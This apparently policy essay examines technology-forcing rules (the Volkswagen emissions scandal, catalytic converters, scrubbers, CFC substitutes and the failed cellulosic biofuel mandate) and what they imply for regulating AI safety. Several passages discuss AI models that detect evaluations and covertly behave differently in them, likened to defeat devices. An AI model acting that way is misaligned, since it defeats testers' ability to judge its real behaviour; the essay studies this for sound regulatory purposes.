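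The engineers installed portable analysers in the cars and drove them over five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including the Los Angeles street route on which the EPA had modelled its laboratory schedule. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results a year later. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the official test on the rollers at California's laboratory, with emissions at roughly half the limit or less.

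The high readings had no obvious innocent explanation. None of the cars had signalled a fault, and their engines were warm during the road tests, so cold starts could not account for the readings. The BMW mostly met the limit, so it was achievable on the road. The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, although they stayed below it on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on.

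Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their report did not accuse anyone of cheating. Thiruvengadam says the team found no defeat device, the legal term for equipment that disables a car's emission controls in normal driving. California's air regulator took up the investigation. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but the regulators kept asking questions. Thiruvengadam quotes an email in which Oliver Schmidt, then the company's head of environmental compliance in the United States, told a colleague, "If we are not honest, everything stays as it is."

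Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California regulator on 3 September 2015 that the cars contained a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation two weeks later. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. These inputs closely matched the official procedure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On rollers, for instance, a car drives for miles without anyone turning the steering wheel.

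EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, were affected, and that some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Thiruvengadam suggests that the company wanted to keep the price below $35,000, avoid warranty repairs and spare owners from refilling a tank of urea, which some diesels use to clean their exhaust. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion. The following year it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

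A product that detects the test can make q equal to 1, and the bound is then also 1. Volkswagen's cars met the emissions limit on the rollers but exceeded it on the streets the rollers simulated, because the software treated much the same drive as a different situation. A tester could therefore repeat the official procedure any number of times without learning anything about emissions on the road.

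Some AI models can also tell tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this became more common during 2025 and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the legal term to any AI system that detects an evaluation and covertly behaves differently in it, whether or not anyone designed it to. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it, and much of the evidence that models behave differently comes from artificial experiments. But testers can no longer assume that a model will behave the same way in real use as it did in the test.

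The legal remedy used against Volkswagen would also work poorly for AI. Engineers had written Volkswagen's software, so regulators could demand an explanation and eventually get one. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular output. If a model behaves differently under test because of something it learned in training, its developer may have no deliberate act to admit or explain.

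### Repairing the test and building new ones

A defender of forcing rules could answer that the exhaust test was never very good and that regulators fixed it over time. The schedule left out high speeds, and its designers had reduced the accelerations because the rollers of the day could not handle more than 3.3 miles per hour per second. In 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to make the test reflect actual driving. The EPA completed the revision in 1996, adding a schedule for aggressive driving, another for driving with the air conditioning on, and rollers that simulated the road more accurately. Carmakers objected that a more realistic test would in effect tighten the limits. The changes did not apply to all new cars from most manufacturers until the 2002 model year, about 35 years after engineers recorded the first commutes.

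Regulators made further repairs to emissions testing after the Volkswagen case. A week after sending Volkswagen a notice of violation, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. European regulators were already planning to add road tests to their approval procedure. *An Assessment of Emissions from Light-Duty Vehicles* reports that they also considered random driving schedules, so that manufacturers could not tune a car to a known sequence. ICCT (2014) had already assembled road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips.

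This history shows that a forcing rule can work even with a flawed test. It worked in the 1970s because the most practical way to pass was to fit a device that also cleaned the exhaust on the road. By 2009, engine computers had made it cheaper to pass without cleaning the exhaust on the road. The EPA had considered this possibility as early as 1995, when it asked for comments on whether more sophisticated vehicle computers called for a stricter rule on defeat devices.

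For AI, then, it matters whether the easiest way to pass a safety test is to make the model safe, and often it may not be. A developer can train a model on material that resembles a published test, and the score will improve whether or not the model behaves better elsewhere. Regulators could vary the test, as the Europeans considered doing, and keep its details secret. This would make narrow preparation less useful, but regulators would still not know how the model behaves in kinds of situation that no version of the test includes.

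A more ambitious reply is that people can develop new measurements, and that regulation often becomes possible only after they do. Satellite images let regulators trace methane leaks to particular oil and gas sites, and genetic sequencing of bacteria lets health agencies trace food poisoning outbreaks to their source. On this view, a shortage of good AI tests is a reason to invest in measurement. Engineers could make evaluations cheaper and more realistic, and develop secure ways for outside auditors to examine a model without exposing trade secrets. This view seems to have support, as *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus among experts and governments that the gap needs closing promptly.

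The law had helped to create the kind of portable analysers used in the Volkswagen case. In 1998 six makers of heavy diesel engines reached settlements with the US government that required accurate measurement of emissions on the road. The companies hired West Virginia University to assess the available technology and propose a mobile system. The resulting standards for engines in use led to more research on portable equipment (Kappanna, 2015, *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*). Fifteen years after the settlements, engineers at the same university put portable analysers into a Jetta and a Passat. A legislature could similarly start by forcing better measurement of AI, then set a safety standard once the instruments existed.

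This reply holds for many failures. A developer that monitors how people use its model is sampling real use, which provides billions of trials in situations the model has actually met. This monitoring should reveal any failure that is fairly common and easy to recognise, and a regulator could set a limit on such failures.

Monitoring real use is much less help with rare and severe failures. The Volkswagens exceeded the limit on all five routes, so testing two cars was enough to raise the alarm. Testing three models, or 3,000 conversations, would probably not reveal a failure that occurs once in a million uses. The excess pollution also did its damage gradually. The damage was serious (Thiruvengadam's timeline mentions an estimate by MIT researchers of at least 1,200 premature deaths in Europe), but regulators could still recall the cars and limit the total. If an AI failure is catastrophic,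 monitoring may detect it only after it has happened. Monitoring also can't provide the evidence required by a rule that demands proof of safety before release, because there is no real use to monitor yet.

The new instruments in the other examples also had something to detect. Methane was already escaping from the wells, and nitrogen oxides were already coming out of the tailpipes. A model's behaviour in a situation that has never arisen cannot yet be recorded. Better tests can cover some untested situations and so reduce q, but a general-purpose model will keep encountering new ones. To make any claim about those, a developer needs a reason to expect good behaviour to carry over, which requires a scientific advance as well as a better instrument. That reason might come from methods that let researchers see how a model works inside.

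Barnett and Thiergart suggest that, in the meantime, a regulator could require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. One such assumption would be that conditions in real use don't differ in important ways from those in the tests. A developer could pass or fail this review, but the result would depend on the panel's judgement, and another panel might decide differently. Developers would also have no number to work towards, whereas carmakers in the 1970s could measure how far each new design was from the emissions limit.

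## Forcing engineering and forcing science

A good test lets a firm check whether it has succeeded, but the firm still needs some idea of what to try. In 1970 carmakers already knew of a kind of device that might meet the exhaust limits. Making it cheap and reliable enough to sell was an engineering problem. In such a problem, engineers can list the remaining steps and roughly estimate the time and money each will take. In a scientific problem, nobody knows what principle would work, so nobody can list the steps.

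### What catalysts still needed in 1970

Carmakers were arguing about catalysts well before the Clean Air Act of 1970. In January 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, gave fellow engineers a paper titled "We've done the job—What's next?" He opposed what he called catalytic afterburners and estimated that developing further controls would cost the country $10 billion. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, reports that Heinen also doubted the health benefits and expected cars to use more fuel, but none of these objections was about whether the chemistry would work.

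A catalyst can turn carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water, but it was difficult to keep one working in an ordinary car. Oil companies added lead to fuel to stop engines knocking, and the lead bonded with the catalyst and disabled it. Carmakers could not fix this alone, so the government had to negotiate the removal of lead with carmakers and the oil industry. Johnson writes that none of the three was satisfied with the result. A converter also needed a consistent exhaust gas and combustion temperature, so the engine needed other emission controls and sensors, and sensors were not yet very reliable.

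Nitrogen oxides were harder to control because they form when fuel burns at very high temperatures, and in the 1960s engineers had often raised the temperature to burn fuel more completely. Lowering it again risked leaving more fuel unburnt. Engineers first recirculated some of the exhaust through warm engines, but this did not cut nitrogen oxides enough. The three-way converter eventually solved the problem. It treats all three pollutants and had become the favoured technology by 1981.

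Engineers could start from a sound principle and still not succeed by a given date. In the late 1970s Ford tried a system that injected fuel directly into the engine's cylinders, but it failed to meet the tightening standards and Ford cancelled it. Engineers needed well over a decade more to make direct injection good enough.

### Scrubbers and substitutes for CFCs

Scrubbers, most of which use wet limestone to absorb sulphur dioxide, are older than catalytic converters. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces the first commercial ones to London in 1926. When the EPA set its limit for new American plants in 1971, only three commercial units were running in the United States. Power companies sued, arguing that nobody had adequately demonstrated the technology.

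They had a point, because early scrubbers corroded and clogged, and crews sometimes had to shut one down after a few days and clear it with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. Much of the improvement came from running them, as operators learned the chemistry and some companies hired chemical engineers. Taylor and colleagues found that each time the total electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating them fell by 17%. The cost of building one halved in about 20 years.

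The third case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals that industry used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, lists 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts considered the best substitutes. Chemists had known of these molecules in theory for decades, but still had to learn how the molecules behaved when heated and cooled, whether they were toxic and how they would affect the environment.

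Some substitutes were further along than others. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, the chemical company DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But after the Protocol, the UN's environment programme, UNEP, reported in a technical text that nobody was yet testing a substitute for low-temperature refrigeration.

| Technology | Rule | What existed | What was missing |
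|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic converters | US exhaust limits, 1970 | The basic chemistry and low-emission experimental cars | Unleaded fuel, durability, reliable sensors, an answer for nitrogen oxides |
| Scrubbers | US limit for new power plants, 1971 | Commercial units, three of them in the United States | Reliability, skilled operators, lower costs |
| CFC substitutes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A list of promising molecules and a patented process for one | Safety data, manufacturing processes, adapted equipment, candidates for some uses |

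The CFC substitutes needed the most new knowledge, but even there researchers knew which molecules to study.

### When research pays

Suppose that a firm has a probability p of complying with a rule if it does no research, and p + q if it does. Let s be the probability that the government enforces the penalty on a firm that fails, V the profit the firm would then lose, and C the cost of the research. Without research, the firm's expected loss is (1 − p)·s·V. With research, it is (1 − p − q)·s·V + C. The research is therefore worth paying for if:

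q·s·V > C

Take a firm that has no chance of complying without research, $2 billion of profit at stake and a 50% chance of facing the penalty. It is considering a research programme that costs $200 million. The figures are invented, and only q differs between the two problems:

| | Engineering problem | Scientific problem |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of complying (q) | 60% | 2% |
| Chance of enforcement (s) | 50% | 50% |
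| Profit at stake (V) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected gain (q·s·V) | $600 million | $20 million |
| Cost of research (C) | $200 million | $200 million |
| Decision | Invest | Do not invest |

A tougher rule barely helps with the scientific problem. Even if enforcement were certain, the expected gain would rise only to $40 million. The firm would need ten times as much profit at stake to break even, and a regulator can threaten only the profits the firm has.

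The firm could also spend money lobbying to weaken the rule. If lobbying cut the chance of enforcement from 50% to 40%, a firm that could not comply would save an expected $200 million, ten times what the scientific research is worth to it. A firm that had already done the engineering research would gain only $80 million from the same lobbying, because it would probably comply anyway. This fits Hart's account of the lobbying against California's zero-emission mandate.

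The inequality also leaves out what other firms gain. If ten firms face the same scientific problem and can copy one another's discoveries, a $200 million research programme that is worth $20 million to each firm just covers its cost. But the firm that pays for it loses $180 million while the other nine benefit for free, so each would rather wait for a rival to do the work. Patents reduce this problem for devices because inventors can charge others to use them, but it is much harder to charge for an explanation of why something works.

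Taylor and colleagues also point out that clean air is a public good, so firms have little private reason to invest in pollution controls, and demand for them depends on the government. Firms sometimes deal with copying by sharing the cost of research. In the 1970s, 19 companies formed a panel that eventually put at least $20 million into university and government research on CFCs and related chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

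### Demand-pull and technology-push

Governments can encourage invention by creating a market for it, which economists call demand-pull, or by making it cheaper to produce, which they call technology-push. A forcing rule is a demand-pull policy, and public research funding is a technology-push policy.

The history of scrubbers seems to favour demand-pull. The US government had funded research on controlling sulphur dioxide since 1955, but inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year before the late 1960s. After Congress provided for national standards in 1970, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. Taylor and colleagues also compared how well each kind of policy explained the yearly patent counts. In the longest-running dataset, laws and expected laws explained 39% of the variation and public research spending explained 4%. In a narrower dataset, regulation explained 64%.

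These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. Taylor and colleagues decided in which years inventors were likely to be responding to a law, which makes it easier to find a match between laws and patents. The two policies were also connected. Public research spending peaked in 1975 because the EPA wanted to prove that scrubbers worked, partly in case power companies challenged its standard in court again. And patent counts leave out some of what the research spending produced. Taylor and colleagues describe a test site that the EPA funded in 1972 as key to the scrubbers now in use around the world.

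They advise combining the two policies. They warn against funding research and waiting for the technology to mature before regulating, because without a market few companies will try to improve it and nobody will gain experience running it. This argument is persuasive for scrubbers, which had existed for more than 40 years. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, a 2001 analysis of plant-level data, found that the patents prompted by pre-1990 scrubber requirements made scrubbers cheaper to run, but found little evidence that the scrubbers removed more pollution, which suggests that the task was limited.

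The case for public research is stronger when firms lack basic knowledge, because rivals can share that kind of knowledge most easily. Some of the basic knowledge about refrigerants came from NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory. While governments were tightening the Montreal Protocol, NIST measured the properties of many new candidates and compiled them in a reference database.

### The test US courts apply

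American judges have had to decide how much evidence a regulator needs before it can require a technology that doesn't exist yet. In 1980 the EPA limited soot from diesel cars to 0.20 grams per mile, starting with the 1985 model year. It was counting on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off. The filter needed to last 50,000 miles, but the best one reported to the EPA had lasted 12,800, in a car that avoided hills, hard acceleration and speeds above 45 miles per hour. It caught only 55% of the soot.

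The EPA called the remaining work "engineering problems" that depended more on resources than on a breakthrough. General Motors replied that it was "totally impossible" to say when anyone would develop a successful system. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit sided with the agency in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981).

Under the court's test, the agency must do three things:

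- Answer any theoretical objections to the technology.
- Identify the major steps that remain.
- Give plausible reasons for believing that industry can complete each step in the time available.

The agency does not have to solve every problem in advance. For the trap-oxidizer, the remaining steps were to find a durable filter material, choose a way to burn the soot and develop a control that would start the burning automatically. The judges accepted the EPA's reasons for optimism, which included rapid progress over the previous 18 months and the carmakers' own statements that 1985 was possible. They were also more willing to defer because the deadline was several years away, which gave the EPA time to relax the limit before mass production began if its forecast proved wrong.

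The test applies to limits that the EPA sets under its general powers. Those limits must be technologically achievable. Congress itself wrote the 1970 exhaust limits into law, so nobody had to show that they were achievable.

The EPA's forecast proved wrong. By October 1983 the start date had moved to 1987, and *Trap-Oxidizer Technology for Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, a technical paper from that month, still discussed the work that remained. Mercedes fitted the filters to some of its 1985 cars in California, as its engineers Abthoff, Schuster and colleagues (1985) reported in *The Regenerable Trap Oxidizer*, but California's limit was 0.4 grams per mile, twice the planned federal one. *In-use performance of Daimler-Benz light-duty diesel particulate-trap oxidizers* found that seven of ten such cars, tested after 30,000 to 50,000 miles, emitted less than 0.35 grams per mile on the first try.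 Mercedes soon abandoned the filters, mainly because it had trouble controlling the burning, DieselNet reports.

In the 1981 case, General Motors cited an EPA test that had burned a hole in a trap. The judges replied that this anecdote did not show that proper control was unfeasible. They were right, since modern diesel filters work, but solving the problem took much longer than the EPA had predicted. In 1999, according to the filter maker Corning, existing filters were still prone to melting under severe conditions. A rule can therefore pass the court's test and still set its deadline many years too early.

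### Whether pressure can produce new science

The diesel filter supports an objection to distinguishing engineering from science. The EPA and a court looked closely at the problem, called it engineering and were very wrong about the date, so perhaps the distinction is clear only in hindsight. Pressure might also produce new science, in which case waiting for a list of steps would be too cautious.

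The Montreal Protocol is a good test of this. Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned the 14 CFC substitutes and compared them with those for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes, and the numbers were not rising. Dugoua estimates that the agreement then increased patents by 400% and articles by 500%. A second method, which builds a comparison group to match the substitutes' earlier history, gives smaller increases of 135% and 180%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both methods show large increases in published science as well as in patents.

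Patents for the substitutes rose gradually after countries signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had already found the substitutes and were keeping them secret until governments acted, patents should have jumped immediately. DuPont's progress was also gradual. The trade publication ACHR News reports that DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for new refrigerants by the end of 1989, and that the company introduced its first products in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994. DuPont's earlier work on HFC-134a shows that industry had a head start, but it evidently still had a lot to learn.

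So pressure did produce new science, and a regulator shouldn't rule out a target just because reaching it requires more. But most of that science involved testing known candidates. Dugoua describes the substitutes as new to the industry, not new to the world. Researchers already had a list of candidates and established ways to find out whether each was toxic or would work in a refrigerator, and pressure made them go through the list faster. The case provides no evidence that pressure can produce such a list when nobody knows what belongs on it.

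The negotiators also avoided relying entirely on a discovery. Dugoua argues that they set the 1987 target at a level industry thought it could reach with enough research, and agreed to a complete ban only in later amendments, after the work was under way. Firms could make some of the early cuts by recycling CFCs or using them more efficiently. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 users had switched to related fluorinated chemicals in only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals. In the rest, they had changed to different technologies, contained the chemicals or done without them. If a hoped-for invention is late, firms can use such alternatives to meet a limit on a harmful substance. They have far fewer options under a rule that requires them to supply a new product, as the US mandate for cellulosic biofuel did.

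## The cellulosic biofuel mandate: a forcing rule that failed

In 2007 Congress ordered American fuel companies to start using cellulosic biofuel, which nobody yet made commercially. This fuel comes from inedible plant material, such as corn stalks, wood chips and grasses, and from waste. The law called for 16 billion gallons a year by 2022, but production of liquid cellulosic fuel has never reached 1% of that.

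### Why woody plant matter is hard to turn into fuel

Most American ethanol comes from corn starch, which breaks down easily into sugar. The rest of the plant also contains sugars, in the form of cellulose and hemicellulose, but they are hard to reach because a tough material called lignin surrounds them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015) describes three steps for turning this plant material into ethanol. Pretreatment weakens the plant wall, hydrolysis uses acid or enzymes to split the cellulose into sugars, and fermentation turns the sugars into ethanol.

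Making ethanol from stalks was largely laboratory work in 2007, according to the economist Miranowski's *Technology Forcing and Associated Costs and Benefits of Cellulosic Ethanol* (2014). A commercial plant has to carry out the same steps on truckloads of stalks, day after day. Experts consulted for GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, explained why that is harder. Solids are slower and more complicated to handle than liquids or gases. Workers may have to grind the stalks to a uniform size and remove rocks and dirt that would damage the equipment. Large stores of dry stalks can catch fire, as happened at one plant. Producers also had no established market for stalks, so they had to negotiate with farmers one at a time, which could take longer than building the plant.

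The experts estimated that a biofuel technology needs 12 years to get from the laboratory to commercial scale if every step goes well. One company's representative said it takes 15 to 25 years.

### What Congress required and what producers made

The law required 100 million gallons in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012, with the steepest increases scheduled for later years. The origin of these numbers is unclear, and the Congressional Research Service found little analysis behind them, although some supporters had argued in 2007 that the technology was close to commercial use. In *Fueled by Crisis*, a political science dissertation, Breetz (2012) counts the mandate among three "crash programs" for alternative fuels that had unachievable technological goals and, oddly, no major advocates.

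Producers earn a credit for each gallon they make, and refiners and importers of gasoline and diesel must hand in enough credits every year. Congress foresaw that production might fall short, so it required the EPA to forecast the next year's output each November and, if the forecast was below the figure in the law, to lower the requirement to the forecast amount. Refiners could then meet the reduced requirement by buying "waiver credits" from the EPA instead of fuel.

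The EPA cut the 2010 requirement to 6.5 million gallons and the 2011 requirement to 6 million. Producers made none in either year. The agency cut the 2012 requirement from the statutory 500 million gallons to 10.45 million ethanol-equivalent gallons (a unit that adjusts for the energy in different fuels), or about 2%. Producers earned credits for 21,810 gallons that year. Blue Sugar Corporation had made 20,069 of those gallons and exported them to Brazil, so its credits could not count, which left 1,741 gallons of diesel.

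### The plants that closed

Range Fuels was supposed to open the country's first commercial plant, turning Georgia wood into 20 million gallons of fuel. The Rural Blog's *Market for cellulosic ethanol sours* (2011) reports that the plant ran out of money and closed before it became commercially viable. The company had up to $156 million in federal loans and grants, and the government eventually forced it to liquidate the factory, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Range Fuels Cellulosic Ethanol Plant Fails, U.S. Pulls Plug*. Another company, KiOR, started a plant in Mississippi in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy two years later.

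Three larger companies then tried to make ethanol from corn stalks and leaves. Biodiesel Magazine's *Property Reincarnations* calls them the "big three": Abengoa in Kansas, DuPont in Iowa, and POET-DSM, a joint venture also in Iowa. Each plant had a nominal capacity of 20 to 30 million gallons a year. Even at full capacity, the three together would have made less than the law had required for 2010.

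The Department of Energy gave Abengoa $97 million and a $132.4 million loan guarantee. EESI's *Is Cellulosic Ethanol Dead?* reports that Abengoa's plant sold in late 2016 for $48.5 million, a fraction of what it had cost to build. DuPont gave up on its plant in 2017, about two years after opening it.

POET-DSM lasted longest. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cellulosic ethanol struggles to climb commercialization ladder*, POET planned in 2011 to copy the process at 27 of its corn ethanol plants and license it to others, and aimed to eventually produce 3.5 billion gallons. FERN's *Shadows of twilight darken the age of cellulosic ethanol* reports that at the opening in 2014, POET's chief executive said that what some called a "fantasy fuel" had become a reality. The machinery that moved stalks and cobs through pretreatment was a bottleneck, and POET sued the engineering firm that had designed it.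 The venture suspended production in November 2019.

### American Petroleum Institute v. EPA

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, challenged the 2012 requirement in the D.C. Circuit, the court that had upheld the diesel soot limit in 1981. The EPA had forecast 8.65 million gallons of production (the 10.45 million is the same amount in ethanol-equivalent gallons), while the government's energy statisticians had forecast 6.9 million. The EPA said it had weighed the uncertainty against the aim of "promoting growth in the industry".

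Judge Williams wrote for the court in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) that a "projected volume" means a prediction of what will actually happen. The EPA had deliberately accepted a greater risk of guessing too high than too low, which the law did not allow. The court struck down the 2012 figure, and the agency replaced it with zero.

The court had previously upheld rules based on future technology, but Williams wrote that in those cases government pressure had "joined forces with industry specialization and competence". Here the EPA was pressing refiners, and he summed up the arrangement as: "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The producers, rather than the refiners, had the expertise, the plant, the capital and the chance of profit.

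The ruling is narrower than that line suggests. It interpreted the clause on forecasts and left Congress free to put the duty on refiners. In the same opinion, the court let the EPA keep its full 2012 requirement for advanced biofuels, the wider category that includes biodiesel and sugarcane ethanol. Williams saw no great obstacle to making these fuels, and low estimates of their supply seemed to him to reflect a lack of buyers, which continued pressure would tend to correct.

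Economists had a reason to defend even the cellulosic duty. A year before the ruling, Legal Planet's *An Economist's Perspective on Technology Forcing* (2012) argued that a firm under gentle pressure will pretend to try hard, and that a fine is a stronger incentive. A duty on buyers can also give sellers an incentive, because a refiner that needs credits will pay extra for fuel that comes with them. The prospect of that premium helped attract Abengoa, DuPont and POET, which did have relevant expertise.

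But the premium was limited, because a refiner had little reason to pay more for cellulosic fuel than for the alternative, a waiver credit plus a gallon of some other advanced biofuel. The waiver credit cost $1.56 for 2010 and $0.42 for 2013. Refiners bought about 4.25 million credits for 2011 at $1.13 each, so missing the target cost the whole industry about $4.8 million. Under the 1970 exhaust law, a single carmaker could have owed that much for selling 480 uncertified cars.

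Miranowski estimated that, with oil at $100 a barrel, the price producers could afford to pay for plant material fell $0.85 to $1.50 per gallon of fuel short of what suppliers needed to break even. The 2013 waiver credit and a federal tax credit of up to $1.01 together came to $1.43, which would nearly have covered the top of that range. But producers could not count on the money, because Congress repeatedly let the tax credit expire and then renewed it retroactively. One producer told GAO that companies could not rely on the tax credit when deciding whether to invest.

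### Counting biogas

In July 2014 the EPA began counting natural gas made from biogas as cellulosic biofuel. Biogas forms when organic waste rots in landfills, sewage works and tanks of farm manure. Companies can purify it, then compress or liquefy it for trucks and buses that run on natural gas. Of the 33.4 million credits producers earned for 2014, biogas accounted for 32.6 million and cellulosic ethanol for about 0.7 million.

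The requirement then began to track a real supply. The table combines the Congressional Research Service's early figures with later ones from the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*, in millions of ethanol-equivalent gallons:

| Year | Required by the 2007 law | Required by the EPA | Credits earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
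| 2011 | 250 | 6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45, later 0 | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 |

Purified biogas earned 99% of the credits in 2022, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. All other fuels therefore came to roughly 7 million gallons, or 0.04% of what Congress required that year.

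Even biogas is now falling short, and the EPA has cut its 2025 requirement from 1.38 billion gallons to 1.21 billion. EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026) sets 1.36 billion for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027, which is about 9% of the old target for 2022. Companies can make more biogas than the country's natural gas vehicles can burn, according to the full text of the rule, EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026). The second source is ethanol from corn kernel fibre, which the agency expects to make up about 1% of output at the corn ethanol plants that produce it. The agency forecasts no other cellulosic fuel for either year, because no producer has yet sustained production in the United States. Refiners have already returned to the D.C. Circuit to challenge the rule, with American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers' *Petition for Review* (2026).

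This is arguably a late success. The law defines cellulosic biofuel by its source material and its greenhouse gas emissions, which must be at least 60% below those of the fuel it replaces, so the fuel doesn't have to be a liquid. Purifying landfill gas for vehicles is expensive, and a producer told GAO that revenue from the credits made it worthwhile. Annual credits grew about thirtyfold in the decade after 2014. *Do big goals lead to bad policy?* (2020), a case study of the mandate, argues that the mandate's flexibility about types of fuel allowed biogas to develop.

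However, companies were capturing biogas well before the mandate. Powell (2018), in *Effectiveness of the Renewable Fuel Standard in Sparking Innovation*, points out that the new definition let in technologies older than the 2005 law that created the fuel programme, and that the EPA had been encouraging them since 1994. The mandate gave an existing technology a much larger market, which may well have been worth doing, but this is weak evidence that forcing works because it was mostly relabelling. Nobody found a cheap way to break down stalks and wood, and the EPA met the shortfall by counting a fuel that did not need one.

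### Why the mandate failed

Low oil prices, a popular explanation for the mandate's failure, can help to explain why the later plants closed, but the early targets failed while oil was expensive. Gasoline cost more than $4 a gallon in May 2011, a year in which producers made no cellulosic fuel, and did not fall below $2 until early 2016. When POET-DSM's plant later closed for good, the agronomist Emily Heaton said that converting corn stalks was easy and that competing with cheap petroleum was the hard part, as OK Energy Today's *Another Iowa ethanol plant closes* (2020) reports. The mandate also offset cheap oil somewhat, because the price of a waiver credit rises as oil gets cheaper, as the biotechnology industry's trade body notes in BIO's *Renewable Fuel Standard*.

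Financing was difficult because a first plant is expensive and often runs into problems that appear only at full scale, and the recession after 2007 made it harder. Even so, one estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service puts federal grants and loan guarantees to just eight companies at $928 million. Some of this support went to the companies that promised the most. IISD's *Diminishing Expectations* argues that start-ups had learned to win funding with unrealistic claims, and that backing Range Fuels may have drawn investment away from better projects that were less heavily promoted.

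The waivers did more damage, because they took away most of the pressure on producers. A requirement that drops automatically to whatever producers are expected to make cannot force them to make more. It still gives them a market for what they make, but investors had planned around much larger volumes. A producer told GAO that investors lost confidence after the EPA used its waiver authority in 2013. Congress had written a much narrower waiver into the 1970 exhaust law.

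The waivers alone probably don't explain the failure, though. A stricter EPA could have collected more money from refiners in 2011, but they would still have had no cellulosic fuel to buy. *Do big goals lead to bad policy?* argues that the unrealistic targets themselves contributed to the weak design, because policymakers expected them to be costly and so added waivers, exemptions and other ways to comply.

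Biogas tests Williams's complaint that the duty fell on the wrong firms. Refiners had the same duty to buy credits from biogas companies as from ethanol companies, and they had no more expertise in running landfills than in fermenting corn stalks, yet biogas grew quickly. Putting the duty on customers can therefore work when their suppliers have a technology that is ready to expand. It works badly when the suppliers still have to invent one, because the penalty falls on firms that can't do the research instead of the firms doing it.

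That leaves immature technology as the main cause. GAO's experts called cellulosic ethanol "technologically well understood" in 2016, so the obstacle was practical rather than theoretical. Producers lacked a process that ran reliably and cheaply, and the law gave them about three years to find one. On the experts' best case of 12 years, a technology that was in the laboratory in 2007 would have reached commercial scale in 2019, a year before the law required 10.5 billion gallons. Building enough plants would also have been a problem. Miranowski cites a 2009 National Academies study which found that, even with a robust technology by 2015, companies would have had to add capacity twice as fast as the corn ethanol industry had.

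### Which of these causes apply to AI

Williams's objection does not apply directly to a rule like Miotti's, which would put both the duty and the penalty for failure on the companies that train frontier models. Those companies could do the research themselves, because they employ many of the people best able to work out how to make the models safe. A similar problem could arise if the law made developers depend on outside evaluators for evidence that the evaluators did not know how to produce.

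AI safety assurance has no close equivalent to oil prices. Cellulosic ethanol had to compete with gasoline for customers, whereas safety evidence would be a condition for selling a model.

Over-promising is also a risk in AI safety assurance, which complicates the lesson of the car industry. Carmakers opposed the exhaust limits and exaggerated how hard they were to meet. Cellulosic start-ups had the opposite incentive because they depended on the mandate and on public money, and the EPA's forecasts relied heavily on their claims. An AI developer could have both incentives at different times. It gains by describing safety assurance as impossible before a law passes, but by describing weak evidence as sufficient once its right to release a model depends on that evidence.

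An AI regulator could also repeat the EPA's relabelling. If the deadline arrived and no developer could show that its model was safe, the regulator might accept something easier, such as good results on existing evaluations, and call it safety assurance. The change would be harder to spot than it was with biofuel, because nobody has a unit for safety comparable to gallons of each type of fuel. Biofuel credits record the fuel type, so anyone can look up how many gallons came from landfills and how many from corn stalks.

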